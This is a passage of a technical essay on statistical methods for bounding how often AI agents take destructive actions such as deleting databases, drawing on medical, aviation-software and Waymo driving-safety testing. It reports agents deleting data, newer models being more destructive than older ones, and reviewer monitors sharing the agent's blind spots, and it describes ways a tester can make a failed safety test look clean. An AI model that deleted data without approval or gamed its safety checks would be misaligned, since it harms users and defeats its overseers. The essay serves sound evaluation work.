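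A uniform prior is a poor choice for rare destructive actions. After eight harmless runs of a scenario, it gives an expected risk of 1 in 10 per run. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, gives about 1 in 18. Both estimates are far too high for an agent that does damage once in 10,000 runs.

Results from an older version of the agent could provide a better prior. In simulations by Hariri and colleagues, a few old runs per question improved the ranking of updated models when new runs were scarce, but too many made the ranking worse once new data came in. Old runs could be especially misleading about destructive actions, since Anthropic found in tests that some newer Claude models were more destructive than older ones.

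### Reporting the whole curve

Reporting pass^k for every k from 1 to n avoids choosing one k for all readers. Bjarnason and colleagues plot pass^k and pass@k together this way. For the model DeepSWE-preview, average success was 34.4%, pass^5 was 15.5% and pass@5 was 52.9%. For Devstral-2, which ran in a different scaffold, average success was 63.5%, pass^5 was 49.1% and pass@5 was 76.2%. Between k = 1 and k = 5, pass^k fell by more than half for DeepSWE-preview and by less than a quarter for Devstral-2.

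The curve's drop from k = 1 to k = 2 equals the average of r(1 − r), so it shows how much of the variation occurs between runs of the same task. A curve that levels off suggests a group of tasks that the agent almost never fails. If two agents' curves cross, readers can see at which k the ranking changes and decide whether their own use involves a smaller or larger k.

A curve has drawbacks, though. It is least certain at its right-hand end, where k is close to n, and readers interested in reliability will look there first. All its points come from the same runs, so a lucky set of runs can lift the whole curve. A developer can also advertise the most flattering k, so it is better to choose a headline k before the test.

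The most useful data to publish are probably the raw counts behind the curve, namely the number of runs, successes and destructive runs for each task. These fit in three spreadsheet columns and let anyone calculate pass^k for the k they need, use a different estimator or fit their own model.

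## What zero or few observed events can prove

Tests often produce no destructive runs, and readers then need to know how high the true risk could still be. The calculations below assume that every run is an independent draw from the mix of scenarios the agent will meet in deployment. Real tests rarely satisfy this fully. For example, 30,000 runs of ten scenarios contain much less information about deployment than one run of each of 30,000 scenarios. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for AI agents, warns that people may treat such certificates as unconditional safety claims, although they depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

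### The bound after a clean test

The 95% upper confidence bound, u, is the per-run risk at which n independent runs would all be free of destructive actions only 5% of the time:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the 95% bound is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, for samples of more than 30 patients.

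The exact formula also shows how large a test must be to establish a chosen bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses it to plan small medical trials. Up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients took that dose with a protective treatment and none lost any hearing, researchers could be 90% confident that the treatment had brought the rate below 31%.

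Seven patients are enough because 31% is a high rate. The next table gives the number of clean runs required for much lower rates and their cost at a hypothetical $0.50 per run.

| Bound on per-run risk | Clean runs, 95% confidence | Cost | Clean runs, 99% confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $150 | 459 | $230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $1,500 | 4,603 | $2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $15,000 | 46,050 | $23,000 |
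| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $150,000 | 460,515 | $230,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | $1.5 million | 4,605,168 | $2.3 million |

If no destructive actions are observed, going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 54% more test runs, while lowering the upper bound on their rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. An operator who plans a million deployment runs and wants 95% confidence that the expected number of destructive actions is below one would need about three million test runs with none.

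The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true risk were at or above the bound, a test with no destructive actions would happen at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the risk is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior.

The bound is also only an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Three hundred clean runs are compatible with a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that when a probability is far below 1/n, the observed rate in n samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Drug companies have a related problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators have them use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects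 that appear only after a drug goes on sale. The listed frequency can be higher than the true one simply because the trials were small.

### When a few runs are destructive

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning to any number of events. After k destructive runs in n, the upper bound is the risk at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time:

Σⱼ C(n,j) uʲ (1 − u)^(n−j) = 0.05

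where j goes from 0 to k. When events are rare, the bound is about 4.7/n after one event, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five. One destructive run in 30,000 therefore gives a bound of about 1 in 6,300, compared with 1 in 10,000 after none.

A tester can decide in advance to tolerate some events and do more runs to compensate, which makes a good agent less likely to fail by bad luck. Each plan in the next table gives a 95% bound of 1 in 10,000.

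| Destructive runs allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true risk is 1 in 100,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% | 39% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 10 | 169,600 | >99.9% | 77% |

With the smallest test plan, an agent ten times safer than required fails the test about a quarter of the time. An agent only twice as safe as required usually fails unless the test is several times larger.

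### Why the usual error bars fail near zero

Most published error bars for AI benchmarks rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed. For an observed rate r, the 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

If no events are observed, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates to see how often various intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

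Their success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the approximation does much worse near zero. If an agent with a risk of 1 in 10,000 makes 10,000 runs, there is a 37% chance of seeing no events, which gives an interval of zero width that excludes the true risk. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true risk about 63% of the time. One event gives an interval from about −1 to 3 in 10,000, although risk can't be negative. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for the same result runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

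Bootstrap intervals have the same problem. Testers calculate them by repeatedly resampling the observed results, and resampling a list of zeros gives only zeros. OpenAI warns of this problem in its GPT-5.6 system card, where some monitoring-test scores rested on two to five positive cases and their error bars could be misleadingly small.

Clopper-Pearson intervals seem worth their extra width when the goal is an upper bound on the rate of a destructive action. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a corrected normal approximation, because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. That is good advice for ordinary benchmark scores. But after n trials with no destructive actions, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is about 2.7/n, and an agent with exactly that risk would get through all n trials without one 6.7% of the time, more than the 5%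 a 95% bound should allow.

### How far the prior drives a Bayesian answer

A Bayesian tester starts with a beta(a, b) distribution for the risk and, after k events in n runs, updates it to beta(a + k, b + n − k). The Jeffreys prior sets a and b to 0.5, which makes the expected risk (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to forecast misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, so that a count of zero would not produce a forecast of zero.

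After a clean test, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Here are four possible answers after the same 10,000 clean runs.

| Prior | Expected risk per 100,000 runs | 95% upper limit per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 10 | 30 |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 5 | 19 |
| Optimistic, as if from 1 event in 100,000 earlier runs | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Pessimistic, as if from 10 events in 10,000 earlier runs | 50 | 79 |

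The expected risks differ by a factor of more than 50. With the optimistic prior, the upper limit was already 3.0 per 100,000 before the test, so the 10,000 clean runs barely changed it. The Jeffreys limit is also lower than the limit from the rule of three. An agent with a true risk equal to the Jeffreys limit would produce a clean test about 15% of the time.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should base their prior on what they already know instead of using a supposedly neutral one. They consider a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. Before any data, a uniform or Jeffreys prior gives even odds that the agent causes serious reactions in more than half of all patients, which no doctor would have believed. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the reaction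 rate at 1.8%. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that experience lowers the limit to 0.11%.

They also describe a case where a cautious bound misleads. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder comes out at 1.8% if the rule of three is used for the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% if the expected rate under a prior based on expert advice is used instead. In the same way, a tester who assumes the highest plausible false-positive rate for a judge will be too quick to dismiss a real deletion as a false alarm.

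Winkler and colleagues make a strong case for using informative priors to make decisions. These priors are riskier in a published safety claim, because the developer who picks the prior benefits from an optimistic one, and a new version of the agent may behave worse than the old one. A developer could reasonably publish the Clopper-Pearson bound first, followed by any Bayesian estimate and the prior behind it.

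### Comparing two models with rare failures

Suppose one model has a true risk of 0.003% per run and another has a risk of 0.019%, more than six times as high. In 20,000 runs of each, we would expect only 0.6 and 3.8 events. In 100,000 runs of each, we would expect 3 and 19.

Fisher's exact test suits small counts like these. It takes the total number of events as given and calculates a p-value, the probability of a split between the models at least as uneven as the observed one if their risks were equal. With equal risks and equal numbers of runs, each event is almost exactly like a fair coin toss between the two models. If one model has one event and the other has four, the p-value is 0.375, so the split is unsurprising if the risks are equal. A split of 3 to 19 has a p-value of about 0.0009.

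| Runs of each model | Expected events | Chance of a significant difference (p below 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.6 and 3.8 | 11.5% |
| 50,000 | 1.5 and 9.5 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 3 and 19 | 93% |

At 20,000 runs, the test would usually miss the difference, and about 9% of the time the riskier model would have no more events than the safer one. A developer who reported "no significant difference" would be correct but could easily mislead readers into thinking the models were equally safe.

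Two models can be compared even when one of them has no events. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* points out that no events in one group and a moderate number in the other can be clear evidence of a difference, even though the ratio of the observed rates is zero or infinite. With equal numbers of runs, a split of 0 to 6 has a p-value of 0.03, while a split of 0 to 5 has a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

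Fisher's test is conservative with small counts, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison, which gives the probability that one model is riskier than the other. If one model has 1 event in 20,000 runs and another has 4 in 20,000, a uniform prior gives an 89% probability that the second is riskier. That could be enough to choose between two otherwise similar models, but it is weak support for a public claim that one is safer.

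### What invalidates a bound

The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. Checking the count during the test doesn't invalidate the bound if one destructive run ends the test in failure. The bound can become invalid if the tester lets the agent try again after a destructive run.

Suppose a tester wants to bound an agent's risk at 1 in 10,000 per run and plans 30,000 clean runs. If one run is destructive, the tester extends the test to 47,400 runs, the right size for a test planned from the start to allow one event. After a second event the tester extends it to 63,000, and after a third to 77,500. An agent with a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 should pass 5% of the time, but it passes 7.6% of the time if the tester allows one extension and 10.8% if the tester allows three.

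*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies in simulated environments, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough for 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. It suggests saving effort by adding episodes only while certification is still achievable given the early results, but this would raise the error rate of ordinary Clopper-Pearson bounds.

Rerunning a test after each fix can produce a clean result, with no destructive actions, by chance. If the fixes do nothing and the risk stays at 1 in 10,000 per run, each fresh test of 30,000 runs has a 5% chance of being clean. After ten tests, the chance that at least one was clean is 40%. A developer who tests ten equally risky versions and releases one with a clean record has the same problem. Reusing the scenarios that prompted a fix can also mislead, because the agent may now behave well only in those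 scenarios.

A real fix makes a different agent, so the developer can leave out the old version's failures but must also leave out its clean runs. One valid approach is to use fresh scenarios and divide the 5% error among the attempts in advance. The first attempt could get 2.5%, with the share halving each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, the first attempt then needs 36,900 clean runs, the second 43,800 and the third 50,800.

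Testing many categories also creates more chances to be wrong. Suppose 20 kinds of destructive action are tested separately, and each has a true risk exactly at its 95% bound. If the categories are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a clean test by luck. Dividing the allowed 5% error by 20 for each test corrects for this and raises each bound from about 3/n to 6/n, a fairly small increase. No correction is needed if the tester only wants to bound the risk of any destructive action, because a run then counts as clean only if it contains none of the 20 kinds.

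Comparing many categories can produce false alarms. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used Fisher's test with a threshold of 0.1 to compare models' rates of misbehaviour, and said it had not corrected for multiple comparisons. If 20 categories were compared this way and none had really changed, an average of up to two would look significant by chance. That may be acceptable for deciding what to investigate, but a single significant result is weak evidence of a real change.

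A tester can also turn a failed test into a clean one by choosing the definition of an event afterwards. Suppose an agent deletes one database in 30,000 test runs, and the hosting company later restores it, as happened at PocketOS. If the tester then decides that recoverable deletions don't count, they will report a bound of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 6,300. Either definition could be defensible if the tester had chosen it before seeing the result.

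Preregistration, which means publishing the definitions and analysis before seeing the outcomes, makes such changes visible. Williams and colleagues preregistered a comparison between their forecasts and an older method. They later found an error that had made the older method look worse, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. That is still below 0.05, but they say readers should not treat the result as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

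### Tests that allow repeated looks

Testers can check results after every run if they use a method designed for it. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, describes one that keeps a running score. Before the test, the tester chooses a risk q to rule out, a lower reference risk p₀ that a good agent might have, and an error rate β. The score starts at zero. Each harmless run adds

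ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − q))

and each destructive run subtracts

ln(q/p₀)

The agent passes if the score ever reaches ln(1/β), which is about 3 for an error rate of 5%.

The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the results are at risk p₀ than at risk q. If the true risk is q or higher, this ratio does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the ratio ever reaching 1/β is at most β. Similarly, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever holding $20, however long the game lasts. The runs need not be independent, but the guarantee covers only agents whose risk on each run, given everything that happened before it, is at least q.

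The next table compares this method with fixed-size tests for ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 at 5% error.

| Destructive runs so far | Fixed-size test | Sequential test, p₀ = 1 in 100,000 | Sequential test, p₀ = 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 33,300 | 59,900 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 58,900 | 73,800 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 84,500 | 87,600 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 110,000 | 101,500 |

If no run is destructive, a test that can be stopped at any time needs only about 11% more runs when p₀ is 1 in 100,000. A higher p₀ increases the number of runs needed for a clean pass, but each destructive run then counts less against the agent. An agent with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 would need about 45,000 runs on average with the lower p₀. The tester must choose p₀ in advance, because picking the best column after seeing the results would bring back the original problem.

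Some agents may never reach the passing score, so a real test needs a limit on the number of runs. Singh treats an agent that reaches the limit as unresolved, which is more accurate than calling it unsafe.

A simpler option is to plan a few looks at the data and divide the allowed error probability among them. With two looks at 2.5% each, an agent passes if it has no destructive runs in the first 36,900 or at most one in the first 55,700.

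### "No evidence of the behaviour" and "evidence that its rate is below x"

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding work uses severity levels from 0 to 4. Deleting cloud data without approval is an example of level 3, and level 4 is for behaviour that seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that it has not observed GPT-5.6 Sol taking level 4 actions. By itself, this does not put a limit on the rate of such actions, because the same statement could be true after only ten observed runs.

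*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. With those answers, a reader can put an upper bound on the event rate. If a monitor catches a share s of destructive runs and flags none in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate of destructive runs is about 3/(ns). A monitor that catches half of the destructive runs doubles the bound compared with a monitor that catches all of them.

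Williams and colleagues made the stronger kind of claim when they preregistered the hypothesis that no new type of misbehaviour occurred in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT use at or above a stated rate. Their sample contained about 700,000 replies. They assumed their audit would find any new type that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. The resulting threshold was 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000.

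The audit found no new types. If it could have detected a type from a single occurrence, the rule of three would have given a bound of about 1 in 233,000 for any one type. The actual bound is weaker, mostly because it relies on the more realistic assumption that the audit would catch any type that appears ten times, though even this is hard to verify.

A bound can be valid and still give little reason to think an agent is safer than its predecessor. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures evidence by how much a result should change the odds between two harm rates. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a test of 520 prompts that finds no harm multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, a small change. If they are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result cuts those odds about fourteenfold.

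Kaur concludes that a clean test can be stronger evidence than a single failure, and calculates that it provides 1.4 times as much evidence at a harm rate of 1 in 100. At that rate, the test's 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, so seeing only one also favours a lower rate.

Kaur calculates that if a harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000, observing no harm in up to 100,000 trials can't even halve the odds of that rate relative to a rate half as high. A developer who claims to have cut destructive actions from 1 in 100,000 runs to 1 in 200,000 would therefore need a larger test or a different kind of evidence.

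## What software and driving safety learned about the limits of testing

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the best-known target in the field, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation in a civil airliner. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years, so even a system that just meets the target has roughly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet over that period. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure.

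### Why testing could not reach the target

Also in 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculated how long such tests would take. Butler and Finelli treated the software as a black box that fails on each input with the same small probability, independently of other inputs. If it is allowed to fail only once in a billion 10-hour flights, its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it first failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. One failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a convincing test would take even longer.

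Fixing bugs during testing does not make the required rate practical to reach. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which six programs became more reliable as programmers removed bugs. One program would need 23 bugs removed to reach the required rate, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In their example of a command and control system, increasing total testing time twelvefold raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new and worse bug.

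Littlewood and Strigini also give a Bayesian version of the argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand. Similarly, an agent with 30,000 clean runs would have only a 3% chance of completing the next million without a failure. That is probably too pessimistic for a good agent, because the formula in effect assumes a uniform prior over failure rates. But a much higher estimate would need evidence other than the test.

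Neither paper claims that extremely reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly had at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. Engineers knew the switches were this reliable from years of operating many copies, not from tests before release.

### What driverless cars have shown

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show how their safety compares with that of American drivers. The table gives their results at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement over human drivers if it is real.

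| Goal | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a rate 20% below the human one is lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

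A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the smallest mileage figure for deaths. They drove most of those miles as taxis, so most of the evidence came after release.

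Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to settle how their injury crash rate compares with that of human drivers on the streets where they operate. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 183 instead of 1,024. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% lower, or about 3 instead of 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study over roughly 50 million miles that found a smaller difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. Waymo's own figures show an 84% reduction in injury crashes there, so the result probably also depends on which crashes are counted.

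Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, so Waymo does not report deaths separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance. Even if the cars had none, confidence that they were safer would be just under 95%. With one death, the upper bound on their rate would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. But the 11 billion miles in the table assume that the cars cut deaths by only 20%. If they cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers.

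Results for individual cities can also look stronger than they are. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes in the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

To estimate its effect on deaths sooner, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but the sample excludes crashes that only a driverless car would cause. Anthropic's tests on replayed sessions had a similar bias, since sessions that went wrong for one model can miss another model's weak points.

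### Adding earlier evidence to clean operation

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it in use. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher objects that the RAND calculation ignores this, although nobody would build such a vehicle without abundant precautions. The researcher's own group, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Instead of a full prior, the assessor states one belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal g. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses whichever gives the least reassuring answer. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is below a bound u is at least

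θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − u)ⁿ]

where θ is the initial confidence in the goal and g is lower than u.

Zhao and colleagues set a goal of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Someone who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. Someone who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

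The same formula works for agents. Suppose a developer aimed for a per-run risk of 1 in a million and wants 95% confidence that the actual risk is below 1 in 10,000. The developer needs about 7,500 clean runs if they were 90% confident before testing that the agent met the goal, 29,700 if they were 50% confident, and 51,900 if they were 10% confident.

The saving is real only if the initial confidence is justified. In the 90% case, the test only reduces the remaining doubt from 10% to 5%. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, starting from ignorance, a development method that has succeeded in all n earlier products has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding again. Eight successes in a row would therefore justify 90%. But a developer would have to know that eight earlier agents had each met a goal of 1 in a million, which would be harder to establish than the claim about the new one. A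 better source of confidence might be a simple safeguard that engineers can check completely, such as a credential without permission to delete production data.

The method also shows how quickly evidence loses value when the system changes. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version must drive another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it must drive about 170 million. That is more than the original test because the method no longer assumes any direct confidence that the new version meets the goal. For the agent in the example, after 7,500 clean runs of the old version, the new version would need about 2,100 clean runs at 99% confidence or 19,000 at 80%. It would be hard to defend 99% confidence that a new language model is no worse than its predecessor,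 since Anthropic found Mythos 5 more destructive than the slightly older Opus 4.8.

### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Engineers make hardware more reliable by installing several copies of a component, and some proposed a similar approach for software. Three teams would each write a program from the same specification, and the system would use the majority output. If each program failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more would fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion.

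In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. As Butler and Finelli describe the experiment, the researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs because programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can happen even if the teams have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000 overall, but all the failures occur in the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program fails one time in ten. They will fail together on 1 input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as independence predicts. Redundancy still helps,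 and *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence of some gain over a single version.

This lesson applies to an agent whose commands a second model reviews. A misleading file name that fooled the agent may well fool the reviewer too, even if a different company trained the reviewer. A reviewer that misses 1 in 100 destructive commands in general might therefore miss half of those the agent actually attempts.

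Butler and Finelli argue that engineers would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Agent developers can partly avoid this by provoking the agent into a few hundred destructive attempts and counting how many the reviewer misses. This measures how often the reviewer fails when the agent has already failed. The result is informative only to the extent that provoked attempts resemble natural ones.

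Another response is to avoid depending on very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions works on the same principle, since it protects customers no matter how often agents make mistakes.

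### Releasing in stages

If the evidence can come only from use, a developer can at least limit the damage while collecting it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, which uses the record of operation without failures so far to set a conservative lower bound on the chance of getting through the next period without one. The operator expands use as that bound rises.

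By Littlewood and Strigini's simple formula, the next stage has a 90% chance of being clean only if it is no larger than a ninth of all the runs so far. An agent with 30,000 clean runs could add only about 3,300 more in the next stage, and would need 34 stages to reach a million. Most developers would want to move faster, and could justify it if they had good earlier evidence.

Releasing a new version in stages can limit the damage from a flaw, though it doesn't make the flaw less likely. Suppose the new version deletes something in 1 of every 1,000 runs. Releasing it to everyone for a million runs would cause about 1,000 deletions, while a first stage of 10,000 runs would cause about 10. Staging helps only if someone notices the deletions before the next stage begins. A first stage of that size would also usually miss a flaw that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 runs, because the flaw would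 have only about a 10% chance of appearing during that stage.

### Where agents are easier to test, and where they are harder

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to their conclusion, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure in testing falls from over a million years to 16 days. Flight computers don't qualify, because they handle ten or more inputs a second and a test usually takes at least as long as real operation.

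Agents come closer to the exception. Testers can run thousands of copies at once, reset each environment afterwards and let the agent destroy things without hurting anyone. At ten minutes each, the three million clean runs needed to bound the risk at 1 in a million would take 57 years one after another, but 50 hours on 10,000 machines. A developer could repeat the test for every new model for about $1.5 million each time, at the earlier price of $0.50 per run. No car company could drive 275 million miles again for each software update. Waymo instead pools crashes from all its releases, so its record doesn't show whether the newest release is as safe as the average. It relies on separate checks before each release.

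The old limit on testing can still apply to very widely used agents. If an agent carries out a billion runs a year, keeping the chance of any destructive action that year to 10% would require a per-run risk of about 1 in 10 billion. Demonstrating that would take roughly 30 billion clean runs and cost $15 billion. A deleted database is rarely as bad as a plane crash, though, and an operator who could tolerate 1,000 deletions a year would need only the three-million-run test.

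The lack of a fixed population of scenarios is a harder problem, because extra runs can't make up for situations the test leaves out. Waymo can use public records of crashes and traffic to adjust its human benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive, but its comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its cities has much snow. No comparable data exist for the work people give agents, and that work changes as users learn to trust them. Littlewood and Strigini warned that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to predict it at one site from tests at another.

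## Dividing a budget between more scenarios and more repeated runs

A tester with a fixed budget can write new scenarios or rerun existing ones. New scenarios usually improve an estimate of the average risk more than reruns do, but a new scenario can cost far more than a rerun. The tester also needs reruns to measure how risky a particular scenario is.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose a tester draws T scenarios at random from the deployment mix, runs each one K times, and divides the number of destructive runs by TK. The estimate can be off because the tester happened to draw unusually safe or dangerous scenarios, or because the runs themselves were lucky or unlucky. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard formula for separating these two effects to the evaluation of language models:

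variance of the estimate = B/T + W/(TK)

Here B is the variance of the per-scenario risk q across scenarios, and W is the average of q(1 − q), the variance between runs of the same scenario. More runs per scenario shrink only the second term, while more scenarios shrink both. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the estimate by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

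The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in run outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios:

ICC = B / (B + W)

The ICC is 0 if every scenario has the same risk and 1 if each scenario always ends the same way. For a rare event, it is close to the chance that a scenario that has just produced a destructive run will produce another, which is the resampled rate in the earlier formula for replayed sessions. Of the two agents with a per-run risk of 1 in 10,000, the one that is equally risky in all 1,000 scenarios has an ICC of 0, and the one that does damage in a tenth of its runs of a single scenario has an ICC of about 0.1.

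The right error bar depends on what the tester wants to predict. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, ran one agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of four runs. The agent never solved 83 tasks, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. Only 34% of the variance came from differences between runs of the same task, so the ICC was about 0.66. For one session of 512 runs, the standard error is 1.01 percentage points for predicting a rerun of the same tasks and, by Miller's formula, about 3.0 points for predicting the score on new tasks of the same kind. The usual formula for independent runs gives 1.75 points, which is too large for the rerun and too small for the new tasks.

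### The best number of runs per scenario

Let S be the cost of writing and checking a scenario and R the cost of one run. A budget M then pays for M/(S + KR) scenarios, and the variance becomes

(B + W/K) × (S + KR) / M

When this is multiplied out, two terms depend on K. BRK grows with K and WS/K shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

K = √[(S/R) × (1 − ICC)/ICC]

If a scenario costs $200, a run costs $2 and the ICC is 0.2, the best K is √(100 × 4), or 20. The next table lists what a budget of $24,000 buys. The last column shows how many single runs, each of a different scenario, would give the same precision.

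| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
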